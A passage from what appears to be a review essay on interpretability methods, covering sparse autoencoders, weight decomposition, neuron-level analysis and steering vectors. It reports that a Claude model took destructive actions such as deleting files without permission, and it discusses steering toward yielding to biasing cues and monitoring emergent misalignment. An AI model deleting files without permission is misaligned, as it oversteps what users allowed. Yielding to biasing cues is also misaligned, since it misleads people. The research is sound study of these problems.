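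In a third example, a layer of ten neurons approximates x², and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their activations. That sum corresponds to a single direction in a ten-dimensional space, and nothing in the activations distinguishes it from other directions. One reader who experimented with this case noted that the gradients do reveal the direction, because they all point along it.

One of the two main objections from readers of the post was that researchers already deal with the problem by steering, or by removing a feature and checking the effect. The authors replied that such a check gives some evidence about whether a feature is causal but can't distinguish the model's own feature from another direction close to it. They added that if researchers need information about later computation to find the right features, then studying activations in isolation is not enough.

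The second objection was that an SAE could be useful even if it divides concepts differently from the network. It would be useful to know that a model represents red things and squares, whether or not it stores them separately, and one could add the effects of "red square" and "red circle" to get the effect of red. The authors answered that the same argument applies to raw neurons, since every feature is a combination of them, and that finding the right combinations is the whole task. They agreed that theirs was "not a knockdown argument", which is why the title includes "may be doomed".

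The second objection has some force for monitoring, because a feature that reliably indicates danger is useful however the network stores it. It has less force for editing the network or predicting its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, where the division into units matters.

### Splitting weights instead of activations

The post suggested decomposing a network's weights, which determine what it computes. Apollo Research was already trying this, and introduced a first version of parameter decomposition that it tested on toy models (Apollo Research, 2025). *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied a successor method to GPT-2 small. Ablating up to two small pieces of the weights made the model less likely to associate Tiger Woods with golf and had little effect on unrelated facts.

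The most developed version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

When W acts on an activation h, the first subcomponent contributes (v₁·h)u₁. It reads the projection of h onto v₁ and writes a multiple of u₁. Each subcomponent therefore has one direction for reading and another for writing, whereas the two-step method uses a single direction for both detection and steering.

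A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down so that as few subcomponents as possible count as important. It also requires the output to stay nearly the same when the researchers scale down the unimportant ones by any amount and in any combination. They try random combinations and search for the one that changes the output most.

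Allowing any combination makes this test much stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. If one subcomponent adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. The stricter test also rules out a trivial solution in which the method creates a separate subcomponent for every training text and memorises the outputs. Such subcomponents would interfere with one another whenever several were partly switched on.

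Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important at any one token. When the method had room for eight times as many subcomponents, the number it used barely changed. Transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, instead kept splitting features as their dictionaries grew. This answers part of the objection about units, since the number of units in the decomposition depends little on the size of the dictionary.

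Some mechanisms also involved more than one direction. The model's tendency to attend to the most recent tokens came largely from the interaction between a subcomponent of the attention query matrix and a subcomponent of the key matrix. Both extended over several attention heads. Studying either subcomponent alone, or only a single head, would have missed part of the mechanism.

On the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Fourteen subcomponents reproduced this prediction when all the others were off, but failed completely when the researchers switched some of the others back on in ways chosen to damage the prediction. Under this stricter test, even predicting a closing bracket after "< u" involved 162 subcomponents. An explanation can pass an ordinary sufficiency test and still leave out most of the computation.

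The search optimises the effect of ablation, so good results under ablation are not independent evidence for the subcomponents. Editing a subcomponent provides a separate test. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that was active at the start of emoticons and changed its writing direction to promote the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. But conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case.

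When the researchers ran only the subcomponents rated important, each scaled by its importance, the model predicted text only about as well as it had after 9% of its training. The search for damaging combinations also shows that the ratings are incomplete. After 20 steps, the output had diverged from the original by 0.83 (Kullback–Leibler divergence), and after 320 steps by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a thorough search can exploit random interference between parts that are otherwise inactive, but they have no principle for deciding how much robustness is enough.

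They also draw graphs of how strongly subcomponents influence one another on a given prompt, similar in purpose to sparse feature circuits. These graphs trace the flow of information but leave out how subcomponents combine in the nonlinear layers, so nobody could compute the output from them. The method therefore splits the weights into better-motivated pieces but does not yet explain the whole computation.

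In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call their approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. A commenter doubted this because the method depends on each part mattering for only a few tokens, while the circuits behind a deceptive character might be active almost all the time. The researchers replied that the method had found the two subcomponents for recent tokens even though they are active on nearly every token. They conceded that it would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer that were all constantly active.

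A further problem with reading weights is that some strong connections suggest a function but have none. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe such connections between features that never occur together in the data. The connections are by-products of squeezing many features into a limited space. Activations similarly contain regularities that the network doesn't use, so researchers need to examine both weights and activations.

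Other researchers doubt that networks need decomposing. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own neurons are its natural units and that the field misread the early evidence of tangled neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to inputs that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes "John" for both. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so even if each neuron is readable, one may not be enough to explain a behaviour.

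### What single directions have predicted

Despite these problems, single directions have led to correct predictions. Anthropic steered the earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview with vectors for emotions and personality traits at points where the model had gone on to do something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Vectors for peaceful or relaxed states made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, or traits such as caution had the opposite effect.

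Anthropic then looked at sessions without steering. The positive emotion vectors were more active just before destructive actions than before harmless continuations of similar sessions, while the other two groups were less active. The researchers had chosen these vectors from a large panel because their steering effects were reliable, so those effects could partly reflect selection. But they had not selected for activity in unsteered sessions, so the agreement between the two results is better evidence that the vectors matter without steering.

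*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used a direction to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning that had taught Llama-3.1-8B to give in to biasing cues in a prompt. The direction was the model's mean activation after fine-tuning minus its mean activation before, on prompts without a cue. Adding it to the original model at one layer raised the rate of giving in from 0.18 to 0.87, while a random direction of similar length left the rate at 0.18. The researchers specified this test in advance and computed the direction on other items, but 45 of the 120 test items shared a prompt with one of those items.

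Fixed directions also work for a wide range of concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) tested vectors for 1,035 pairs of opposing features on neutral prompts and found that they steered all three model families it examined. But this result is an average over prompts, so it could hide the kind of reversals that Shafran and Geva describe.

One direction may still not be enough for a practical decision. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked how far models drifted along seven trait directions during fine-tuning, to catch cases where training on narrow data makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Within each type of model, the dangerous versions drifted furthest along the main axis of change, but distance along this axis alone could not separate them from harmless versions.

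When a single direction is too coarse, researchers can use it to find a finer description. Tiwari and colleagues did this with their truth direction by selecting 16 of the SAE's 16,384 features for their alignment with the direction and their large gradient. These 16 features accounted for two-thirds of the direction's effect on the model's answers, and studying them corrected the interpretation of the direction.

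Another refinement keeps the direction fixed and varies where it is applied. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off, because the neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector and the multiple depends on the input. Shafran and Geva found that the product of their three factors identifies the positions in a text where steering works especially well, so researchers could imitate the neuron by adding the direction only at those positions.
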